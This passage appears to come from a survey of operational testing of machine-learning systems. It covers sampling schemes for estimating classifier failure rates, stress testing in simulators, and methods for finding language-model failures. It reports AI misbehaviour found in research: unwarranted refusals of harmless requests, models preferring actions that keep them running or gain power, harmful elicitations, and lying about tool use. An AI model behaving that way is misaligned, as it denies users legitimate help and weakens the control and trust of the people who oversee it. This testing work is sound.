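failures found so far + yᵢ/qᵢ

where qᵢ is the chance of drawing input *i* at that step. On average, the second term equals the number of failures still unlabelled. DeepEST divides each step's estimate by N and averages over all the steps.

The random draws give every input some chance of selection, but that chance can be tiny. In a pool of 10,000, an input that the weighted draws almost never pick has a qᵢ of about 0.00002. If it is picked and fails, it counts as 50,000 failures at that step. Over 200 steps, that one failure raises the estimated failure rate by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for a failure in a plain random sample of the same size.

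The experiments used five pairs of network and dataset, with 200 labels and 30 repetitions. In the last two columns, a value above 1 means that DeepEST's estimate had a smaller mean squared error than random sampling:

| Network, dataset | Failures in pool | Found, random | Found, combined signal | Found, confidence | Relative precision, combined | Relative precision, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
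| ConvNet5, MNIST | 95 | 1.9 | 11.9 | 44.6 | 7.9 | 0.81 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 132 | 2.8 | 24.1 | 65.1 | 16.8 | 0.63 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 1,934 | 37.9 | 70.8 | 106.1 | 2.8 | 0.63 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 641 | 12.6 | 24.9 | 85.0 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 2,952 | 57.3 | 108.7 | 131.2 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

With confidence as the signal, 200 labels were enough to find almost half of the MNIST failures. But the estimates were less precise than those from random sampling on all five pairs. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the 200 labels gave an estimate about as precise as 28 random ones. The combined signal found fewer failures and gave better estimates than random sampling on three pairs.

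With only 30 repetitions, ratios between about 0.5 and 2 could be due to chance. The clear results are the combined signal's three successes and the confidence signal's losses with VGG16. Even the ratio of 16.8 may be too favourable, since 30 runs could easily miss the rare, heavily weighted failures that distort an estimate most.

The networks' errors help explain the pattern. On MNIST they rarely failed when their confidence was above 0.7, but on CIFAR-100 they often failed with high confidence, and those are the failures that carry large weights.

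### Which sampling scheme suits which goal

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight schemes on nine image classifiers and two networks that predict a car's steering angle. They trained the MNIST classifiers on only 7,000 images, which left 60,500 to serve as the operational pool. These are the average numbers of failures among 200 labels, with confidence as the signal for the schemes that use one:

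| Scheme | How it selects | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random (SRS) | Equal chances | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Cross-entropy (CES) | Matches the sample to the pool's hidden-layer outputs | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Gradient-based (GBS) | Groups inputs by signal, then samples where a label most reduces the variance | 28.2 | 68.4 | 86.2 |
| Stratified (SSRS) | Groups inputs by signal, with more labels for large groups with varied signals | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
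| Unequal probability (SUPS) | Draws in proportion to the signal, allowing repeats | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| Rao–Hartley–Cochran (RHC-S) | Splits the pool at random into 200 groups and draws one input from each by signal | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| Two-stage (2-UPS) | Picks a group by its total signal, then an input at random | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| DeepEST | As above | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

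They then counted how often each scheme ranked in the top three across tasks, budgets, signals and levels of accuracy. For precise estimates, SSRS ranked in the top three in 22 of 24 comparisons, GBS and simple random sampling in 12 each, and DeepEST in none. For finding failures, SUPS did so most often, in 10 of 12 comparisons, and DeepEST in eight. SUPS and RHC-S were the best compromises between the two goals, with 23 and 22 of 24.

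A scheme can rank in the top three by a negligible margin. In significance tests on MNIST, most schemes gave about equally good estimates, while DeepEST and 2-UPS gave worse ones. SUPS found nearly five times as many failures there as random sampling, with no evident loss of precision. On CIFAR-100 with the confidence signal, however, GBS, SSRS and simple random sampling all gave significantly better estimates than SUPS.

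The best signal also depended on the goal. For the classifiers, selecting inputs by confidence exposed the most failures in 243 of 270 configurations, while selecting by distance-based surprise most often gave the smallest estimation error.

Another drawback of SUPS when the pool is small is that it can draw the same text repeatedly, and repeated failures give developers nothing new to fix. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) tried seven of these schemes on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified reviews as positive or negative. In 800 draws from a pool of 1,821 texts, SUPS found 350 failures on average. The model's accuracy was 92.25 percent, so only about 141 texts in the pool cause failures, and the count of 350 evidently includes repeats.

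In the same experiments, SSRS, the best estimator in DeepSample, had the largest errors, although it found more than three times as many failures as random sampling. The model was probably so confident about most texts that its confidence varied little within the largest group, which then received few labels, as in the 180/20 split. A scheme's rank on image classifiers may therefore not carry over to another model.

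### Results on code models and generated answers

The largest test of these schemes so far covers language models that classify source code. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) compared 13 schemes on 17 fine-tuned models. The tasks were to recognise code fragments that do the same thing (clones), vulnerabilities, and comments or code that signal technical debt, meaning shortcuts that will need rework. A scheme called KCenterHT, which divides the pool into groups spread across the whole range of the signal, gave some of the best estimates. With 200 labels and the confidence signal, the median results were:

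| Task | Failures, random | Failures, KCenterHT | Failures, DeepEST | Error, random | Error, KCenterHT | Error, DeepEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | 40.6 | 41.7 | 76.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Technical debt | 79.8 | 80.2 | 101.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Vulnerabilities | 77.0 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 8.5 |

The errors are in percentage points. KCenterHT improves the estimate a little but finds no more failures than random sampling. DeepEST finds 18 more vulnerability failures than random sampling, but its estimate is only about as precise as one from 32 random labels. This is a poor tradeoff for models that fail on more than a third of inputs, since a random sample already contains plenty of failures. Oversampling is more attractive when failures are rare, as on MNIST.

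For models that generate answers, recent work mainly tries to reduce the number of labels needed. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that a smaller model can be used to choose which inputs to label when testing a larger one. Liu and colleagues adapted that approach to long answers and found that it did no better than uniform sampling. When the smaller model was confident in an answer and the larger one was not, the input had a low chance of selection and so received a very large weight, which is also a weakness of DeepEST.

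Their alternative has the smaller model answer each question ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. They use this measure to divide the questions into five groups, give more labels to large groups in which the smaller model's answers vary more, and sample at random within each group. All questions in a group then have the same weight, so one misleading signal does less harm. Across four benchmarks, the method reached the same precision as uniform sampling with 15 to 28 percent fewer labels. For a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30.

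*AdaStop* (2026) ranks inputs by DeepGini instead of selecting them at random, labels them from the top, and stops when the estimated fault rate drops below a threshold based on costs. Testers can then see when another label is no longer worth its cost, but as with any top-k selection, they cannot estimate λ this way.

### Alternating assessment and retraining

In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) proposed using the labelled sample first to estimate the network's accuracy and then to retrain it. To reduce labelling, they monitor the network in use with a pseudo-oracle, a program that predicts whether each answer is right. People label a DeepEST sample only if the pseudo-oracle's estimate of accuracy falls more than five percentage points below the accuracy measured before release, or below 80 percent.

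They tried eight cycles on MNIST, with 1,000 training images at the start and 1,000 new unlabelled images per cycle. From the fourth cycle on, they swapped the labels 2 and 7 in the operational data, so that the network's old answers for those digits became wrong. The averages over five repetitions were:

| Cycle | True accuracy | Pseudo-oracle's estimate | DeepEST's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 82.5% | Not needed |
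| 4 | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 88.8% | 85.0% | Not needed |
| 8 | 89.4% | 85.1% | Not needed |

This experiment, unlike the fine-tuning experiment for HDA testing, measured accuracy on new operational inputs after each repair, and accuracy recovered completely. But each DeepEST sample contained 500 of the pool's 1,000 images, and a random sample of that size would have given a similarly good estimate and perhaps as good a training set. Guerriero and colleagues did not retrain on random samples for comparison, so the recovery doesn't show that seeking out failures helped.

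Success also depended on the pseudo-oracle. The one in the table used a rule specifying which digits could appear on each of three forms. It could detect the swap of 2 and 7 because they belonged to different forms, but it would have missed a swap of 1 and 7, which shared a form. A second pseudo-oracle, SelfChecker, relied only on the training data and the network. It estimated accuracy at 86.8 percent when the true figure was 70.0, so it never triggered labelling, and accuracy stayed near 70 percent to the end.

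### Failures outside the pool

All these methods need a pool of real inputs, which a system has only after it enters service or runs in a trial. The experiments on estimation and failures used standard datasets instead of logged inputs, so their "operational accuracy" is accuracy on those datasets. Even with real logs, the estimate applies only to the period and customers that the logs cover.

People must also label the selected inputs, and labeling code may require a security analyst. Labeling mistakes receive the same weights as real failures. In the bank's even split, a clerk who wrongly marks one ordinary digit as misread raises the estimated failure rate by 0.9 percentage points.

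Whatever the weights, sampling can only find failures that are in the pool. If one digit in 100,000 is light on dark paper, a pool of 10,000 digits has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them.

A tester can generate adversarial examples, such as images of light digits on dark paper, discover that the network misreads them, and have developers fix the fault before a customer sends such an image. However, these failures add nothing to the estimate of λ. The images were not drawn from the pool, so they have no πᵢ and do not represent any number of real inputs.

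To include generated images in the estimate, testers need to know how often such inputs occur in use and how the generator's choices differ from that distribution. Suppose 3 percent of the bank's digits are barred sevens, and the network misreads 10 of 100 barred sevens generated with realistic random variation. Barred sevens then contribute about 0.003 to λ. This calculation would not be valid if the ten failures came from a search that steers towards errors. In a simulator, testers can specify the probability of each condition, so they can steer towards failures and still correct the estimate for the bias.

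## Searching for the most probable failure in simulators

An image classifier fails on a single input, but a truck or an aircraft usually fails through a series of events lasting many seconds. Testers look for such failures in simulators, which draw gusts, sensor errors and other people's decisions from specified distributions. The testers therefore know how probable each event is, at least in the simulator, and can search for probable failures directly, without relying on a density learned from images or on resemblance to a seed.

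### Trajectories and the failure distribution

A trajectory is the record of one simulated run, from the starting situation to the end. A disturbance is any random event that the simulator introduces at a time step, such as a gust or an error in a distance reading. Let d(x | s) be the probability of disturbance x when the system and its surroundings are in state s. If the disturbances account for all the randomness after the start, a trajectory τ with T steps has probability

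p(τ) = p(s₁) · d(x₁ | s₁) · d(x₂ | s₂) · … · d(x_T | s_T)

where p(s₁) is the probability of the starting state. This is an operational profile for whole runs, provided that the simulator's probabilities are right. The failure distribution is the same distribution restricted to failures:

p(τ | failure) = p(τ) / λ if τ ends in failure, and 0 otherwise

Here λ is the total probability of all failing trajectories, or the failure probability per run.

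Suppose a drone's landing takes three seconds. Each second independently has calm air with probability 0.9, a moderate gust with probability 0.099, or a large gust with probability 0.001. The drone crashes if it meets at least one large gust, or moderate gusts in all three seconds. A large gust followed by two calm seconds has probability 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00081. Three moderate gusts have probability 0.099³ ≈ 0.00097, which makes them the most probable sequence that causes a crash.

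### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for that most probable failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. The agent chooses the disturbances, and the system under test responds as it normally would. The reward has three parts:

- At each step, the agent receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
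- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failing run scores highest. In the drone example, without the bonus, a crash with three moderate gusts scores −6.94, and one with a large gust and two calm seconds scores −7.12. A calm landing that misses failure by 5 metres scores higher than both, at −5.32. The bonus must therefore be large enough to make any crash score higher than a safe landing.

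HDA testing's local search combines loss and resemblance much as AST combines failure and probability, but testers choose how much weight to give resemblance, whereas AST's disturbance model determines the penalty for an improbable disturbance.

Lee and colleagues applied AST to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, whose probabilities came from a model built from radar records of US airspace. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

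The search found 18 near-collisions from 100 starting situations with two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. One near-collision happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond. The lower aircraft then followed an instruction to climb, towards the other one.

The 18 percent is the search's success rate and is weak evidence of how often ACAS X fails. A later prototype had a near-collision in 0.017 percent of nearly six million simulated encounters based on the same airspace model. The search also held each starting situation fixed, so its score leaves out p(s₁). A failure can therefore score well even if it begins from a very unusual position.

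Lee and colleagues also searched for near-collisions that happen with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS. These resemble the negative flips that retraining can cause in a neural network. They found such near-collisions from 10 of 2,700 starting situations. When they searched for near-collisions that happen only with TCAS, they found them from 22.

### The most probable failure and the total

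Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the most probable failure sets an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. This limit applies to each failure separately, so the others can still add up to much more. The drone has 20 failing sequences of wind. The most probable, three moderate gusts, has a probability of 0.00097. The other 19, which each include at least one large gust, add up to 0.0030, so the total failure probability λ is about 0.0040. A perfect repair for moderate gusts would remove the most probable failure but leave three quarters of λ.

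The most probable failure becomes less typical of actual failures as the number of disturbances grows. Suppose a run has 1,200 independent Gaussian disturbances, a flat boundary separates safe runs from failing ones, and the failure probability λ is 0.00011. The most probable failure lies 3.7 standard deviations from a run with no disturbance. Almost all actual runs, including those that fail, lie about 35 standard deviations from it, because samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie far from its centre. Developers can still use the most probable failure to see which disturbances matter, but it may look unlike any failure that users would meet.

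### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

Testers can avoid relying on one failure by drawing many from the failure distribution, so that common kinds of failure appear more often than rare ones. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, do this with a diffusion model that generates whole sequences of disturbances. Their method, DiFS, works like this:

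1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them, and record how close each run came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that the closest 30 to 50 percent of runs meet.
3. Train the diffusion model to generate a sequence for any requested closeness to failure.
4. Request sequences between the current threshold and failure, simulate them, add them to the data and tighten the threshold. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

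They compared DiFS with AST and with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which repeatedly fits simple Gaussian distributions to the most dangerous samples. The five test problems included a simulated lunar lander with noisy position readings and an F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground, with 1,200 disturbance values per run. To obtain true failures for comparison, they ran enormous numbers of random simulations. The lander alone needed two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Coverage is the share of 1,000 true failures that have a generated run close by:

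| System | λ | Method | Generated runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.00000056 | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | 0.00000056 | AST | 91% | 3% |
| F-16 | 0.00011 | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | 0.00011 | CEM | 42% | 34% |
| F-16 | 0.00011 | AST | 41% | 0.2% |

On the lander, AST produces more failures than DiFS, but almost all of them are alike. A count of failures would rank AST first even though its failures represent very little of the variety the lander would meet. Comparing the two on variety is slightly unfair to AST, which is designed to find a single failure. DiFS doesn't estimate λ in these experiments, so it shows the relative frequency of different failures but not how often the system fails.

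### Estimating the total failure probability

Importance sampling estimates λ by making dangerous disturbances more frequent and then correcting for it, much as inverse-probability weights correct for uneven selection from a pool. If testers simulate disturbances from a distribution q instead of d, each failing run counts as

w = [d(x₁ | s₁) / q(x₁ | s₁)] · … · [d(x_T | s_T) / q(x_T | s_T)]

and λ is estimated by the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. Suppose the drone's testers change the probabilities of calm air, moderate gusts and large gusts to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. About 52 percent of landings now end in a crash, but a crash after one large gust and two calm seconds counts as only 0.016 of a failure. On average, the estimate is still 0.0040.

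Choosing the proposal distribution q is difficult when a run has hundreds of steps. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) uses small neural networks that take the current state and give a Gaussian distribution for the next disturbance. The method, SPAIS, trains the networks to make failing trajectories more likely, in proportion to how probable each one is. Few runs fail early in training, so SPAIS also gives near misses a small weight.

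They gave each method 50,000 runs and repeated each experiment ten times. The baselines were random simulation, a version of CEM that ignores the state, and PG-AIS, which learns q by reinforcement learning. The average errors, as percentages of λ, were:

| System | λ | Random | CEM | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
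| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

Each reference value came from ten million random runs. For the pendulum, only about 200 of those runs failed, so the reference value has an uncertainty of about 7 percent. SPAIS's error on the pendulum is no larger than that.

A search that misses a kind of failure can underestimate λ. The pendulum can fall left or right, but CEM sampled falls in only one direction and underestimated λ by about half.

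### A commercial truck planner

Most of these test systems are simple controllers that researchers use for demonstrations. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran AST and DiFS on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position.

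| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

AST finds collisions with less than a twentieth of the computation DiFS needs, but they are far less probable. If the logarithms are natural, the gap between the average log-probabilities corresponds to a factor with about 600 digits. Some of this gap may reflect how long the runs lasted, because each sum of log-probabilities stops at the collision. Even so, AST clearly did not find the most probable failure, which it is designed to find, since DiFS found much more probable ones.

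The reward settings may be partly responsible. In trial runs, raising the penalty for ending without a collision from 500 to 10,000 increased AST's collision rate from 45 to 96 percent, while the average log-probability fell from −2,465 to −5,360. Each method also had only 1,000 training runs, whereas DiFS had 100,000 for the lander and the F-16. The shorter training may explain why so few DiFS runs failed here.

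Four of the nine collisions that DiFS found were not the planner's fault, because avoiding them required harder braking than the truck was capable of. Warner and colleagues did not estimate λ, and 2,000 random runs without a collision are compatible with a failure probability as high as 0.15 percent.

### Ships and learned components

A stress test can also ignore how probable its scenarios are. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained an agent to steer two ships into the path of a third, which had a simple rule-based collision avoidance system. Their reward favours small changes of course, scored on a bell curve, and adds a bonus for heading towards an interception, but it uses no probabilities from real shipping. The resulting ships move smoothly but try to hit another vessel, which few real captains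 do.

The agent caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. When the researchers changed the third ship's evasive turn from starboard to port, the number dropped to 19. It rose to 55 after they retrained the agent against both versions. A low collision count from an agent trained on an earlier version of a system is therefore weak evidence that the new version is safer.

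All these methods treat the system under test as a black box, so they also work on neural networks. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested several learned components, including a network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a walking robot's controller. They assume that a simulator is easy to run but gives a biased picture of the real system, which is harder to test. Their method uses a few tests of the real system to learn how the two differ, then chooses further tests that are likely to fail and unlike earlier ones.

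In 30 tests of the walking robot, 60 percent of the tests revealed a failure, compared with 50 percent for a rival method. For the most severe failures, the figures were 20 percent and zero, although the experiment had only two repetitions. On photographs of street scenes paired with synthetic copies, 24 percent of the chosen tests failed. Without the steps that encourage variety, 32 percent failed, but the failures were much more alike.

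The method addresses the lack of variety in the failures AST finds, but it does not weight a scenario by its probability in use, so testers would still have to find out which failures users are likely to meet.

### Whether the disturbances match the world

Simulators avoid two of the main difficulties with images, because the probability of each disturbance is explicit and the simulator records whether a collision happened, so nobody has to label the results. But every probability in this section depends on the disturbance model. If that model is wrong, the probabilities can be wrong too, even if the search is perfect.

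The airspace model in the ACAS X tests came from real radar data, but it omitted the alerts about nearby traffic that pilots receive before any instruction to climb or descend. These alerts make pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards another aircraft, so Lee and colleagues expect failures involving such manoeuvres to be even rarer in reality than in their simulator.

Warner and colleagues assumed a level of sensor noise instead of measuring it on the truck. The standard deviation along the road is 1 metre plus 2 percent of the distance to the car, which they regard as an upper limit. They argue that any sensor within this limit should be at least as safe as their results suggest. This holds only if real errors are as independent from one moment to the next as the simulated ones.

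Suppose a collision requires ten successive readings that each place the car more than 1 metre too far ahead. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 metre, this happens in about one in 100 million sequences. If the standard deviation is half that but the error stays the same throughout each sequence, it happens in 2.3 percent of sequences.

Neural networks can easily make such persistent errors. A network that misjudges the position of a dark car at dusk will probably misjudge it in the next frame too. Simulations that replace the network with random noise leave out this kind of failure. Testers could include it by recording the network's errors on real drives and how long they last, then fitting the disturbance model to those records.

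## Testing language models on the queries users are likely to send

Users can send a language model almost any text. If the bank adds a chatbot to answer customers' questions, the chatbot's operational profile has to cover what customers want, which language they write in, how much they know about banking, and what they have already said in the conversation. Zhao also includes the types of document involved and the material the system looks up before answering.

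Fifty intents, ten languages, three levels of expertise and five kinds of conversation history would give 7,500 combinations of these features. A log of 10,000 conversations would contain an average of only about 1.3 per combination, so testers have to estimate the profile at a coarser level, such as intent and language.

### Mixes of tasks and ways of asking

Users with the same request word it differently, so Zhao describes use with two distributions, one for how often each request occurs and one for how often users phrase it in each possible way. The wording can change whether the model answers correctly. In one experiment that Zhao cites, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This result doesn't show how often users choose a format that causes errors.

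The mix of requests can matter just as much. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested several models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions for high-school students. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of the first set correctly and 55.2 percent of the second. If 80 percent of a user's tasks resemble BoolQ and 20 percent resemble RACE-H, its overall reliability per task is

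0.8 × 0.909 + 0.2 × 0.552 = 0.838

Reversing the mix lowers it to 0.623. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much less sensitive to the mix:

| Model | BoolQ | RACE-H | 80/20 mix | 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 55.2% | 83.8% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 85.2% |

The relative difference grows with the number of tasks. If errors are independent, GPT-4o completes ten tasks without a failure 17 percent of the time with the first mix and 0.9 percent with the second.

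Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used illustrative query mixes rather than measured ones, giving RACE-H a weight of 10, 51.7 or 90 percent. The middle value came from the sizes of the two datasets. GPT-4o's low score is odd, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82 percent on the same questions. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers ran the test.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a formula for estimating such a mix from a usage log. If *m* of the log's *M* requests are of one type, the estimated share of that type lies between

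m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where *s* is the weight given to prior beliefs about usage. With *s* = 2, a log in which 12 of 100 requests are card disputes gives a range of 11.8 to 13.7 percent. This range reflects only disagreement about the prior. Sampling error is larger here, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. In their own case study, Tunctürk and colleagues assumed a profile instead of estimating it from a log.

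### Forecasting rare responses

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce an acceptable answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a response shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. Testers can estimate it by running the query many times. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, they can calculate it from the model's probabilities for each word.

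Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to show. For an elicitation probability p, they define a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. They rank the test queries by this score and look at the top one in *n*. For large *n*, the score at that rank is roughly

ψ(n) = A + B · log n

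where A and B are constants. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 queries. The top one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 (10⁻⁴), and the top one in 1,000 has 0.01 (10⁻²), so the exponent halves. A straight-line extrapolation halves it again with each tenfold increase in queries, which gives 0.1 for the top one in 10,000 and 0.32 for the top one in 100,000. Queries in the test produced the behaviour at most one time in a hundred, but the forecast is that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that produces it about one time in three.

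To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many as in the sample. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line-fitting method.

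The forecasts were better for some other behaviours. When the model had to choose between two actions, one of which gave it more power or kept it running, the forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.05.

The highest elicitation probability is a poor guide to λ, the failure probability per input. If one query in 100,000 fails a third of the time, it adds only about 0.000003 to λ. When even one failure would be too harmful, it is more useful to forecast the chance of at least one in the whole deployment. That chance is 63 percent if each of a million queries has only a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure.

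Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when users' queries change. They generated their own queries with a model they had told to seek dangerous information. If one real query in 100,000 seeks such information, 90,000 such queries would appear among about nine billion real ones. A developer would need usage data to estimate that ratio and convert the forecast into a risk per day or per user.

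### Searching over the attributes of prompts

Testers can also search for prompts that make a model misbehave. SURF, a tool introduced by Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looks for ordinary behaviour in the wrong place, such as refusing a harmless request or writing code when nobody asked for it. It searches over attributes, which are short descriptions like "the query is in Russian" or "the query restricts the format of the answer". The tester describes the failure to look for, and the tool then alternates between two phases:

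1. **Generation.** SURF draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts, which go to the model under test.
2. **Scoring.** A second language model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights.

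If an attribute appears in two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80, its weight is 170. An attribute that appears only in a prompt scoring 60 has a weight of 60, so SURF draws it about a third as often.

The search found some strange failures. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help with a routine programming task, apparently because the code involved invoices and vouchers.

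Murray and colleagues report the percentage of the final 75 prompts in each search that caused a failure. For unwarranted refusals, this was 100 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 but 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages are not failure rates in use, because the 75 prompts are the worst of as many as 108,000 under the usual settings of 15 parallel runs and up to 20 rounds.

They also took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways, and ran each version 100 times. Except in the searches for misplaced mathematics, the models still failed tens of percent of the time on average, only slightly less often than with the original wording. These failures therefore occur across many phrasings of a request, so they are more likely to matter than a failure that depends on one exact sentence.

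The prompts may still be rare in real use. The judge had instructions to prefer realistic queries, but realistic queries aren't necessarily common. If a prompt combines five independent attributes, each found in 10 percent of queries, only one query in 100,000 has them all. Some of the prompts are long and peculiar, though the question about 5 + 8 is short and plausible. The attributes came from a public training dataset, not a usage log, so the search uses no data on how often users send such prompts. The bank could add that data by having a model label the attributes of a random sample of its customers' messages.

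Murray and colleagues also tried to repair one failure. Tülu 3, a model with public training data, had learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about who invented something, but it also rejected true ones, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Models trained with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accept true claims, rejected fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90 percent of false ones. These tests check the repair and its most obvious side effect, but not the failure rate on users' other queries.

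### Choosing which prompts to run again

A prompt that fails one time in 50 has a 90 percent chance of passing five runs in a row, but a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 150 runs. Running every prompt 150 times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried to predict which prompts need the extra runs.

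They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of risky requests based on regulations and company policies, and ran each five times on two small models. A classifier learned from the wording and meaning of the prompts which ones tended to produce unsafe responses. It then ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs. To check the ranking, Broadwater and Broadwater ran every prompt another 150 times:

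| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that passed all 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, failed at least once in 150 | 790 | 214 |
| Failing prompts in the top tenth of the ranking | 201 | 40 |
| Expected in a random tenth | 79 | 21 |

The top-ranked tenth of prompts contained 2.54 times as many failing prompts as a random tenth for Qwen, and 1.87 times as many for Gemma. A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, did almost as well for Qwen, at 2.40 times.

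Five runs per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate on this collection, as the rate hardly changed with 150 runs. The extra runs showed only where the remaining failures were. Some of these failures may be mistakes by the automated judge. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and confirmed 81 percent of the failures the judge had flagged among them. Over 150 runs, a judge that wrongly flags even one safe response in 1,000 would report at least one false failure for 14 percent of harmless prompts.

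The ranking also treats every prompt as equally common. AIRBench doesn't record how often users send each prompt, so the bank would have to multiply the predicted failure rates by frequencies from its own log.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers of widely used models have such logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to predict how OpenAI's next model would behave. Their method is close to operational testing:

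1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated grader check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool.
4. Use the share of replies with each kind as the forecast, and compare it with real traffic after release.

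To protect privacy, OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only totals. The sample also leaves out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so it covers only part of ChatGPT's use.

Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
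|---|---|---|---|
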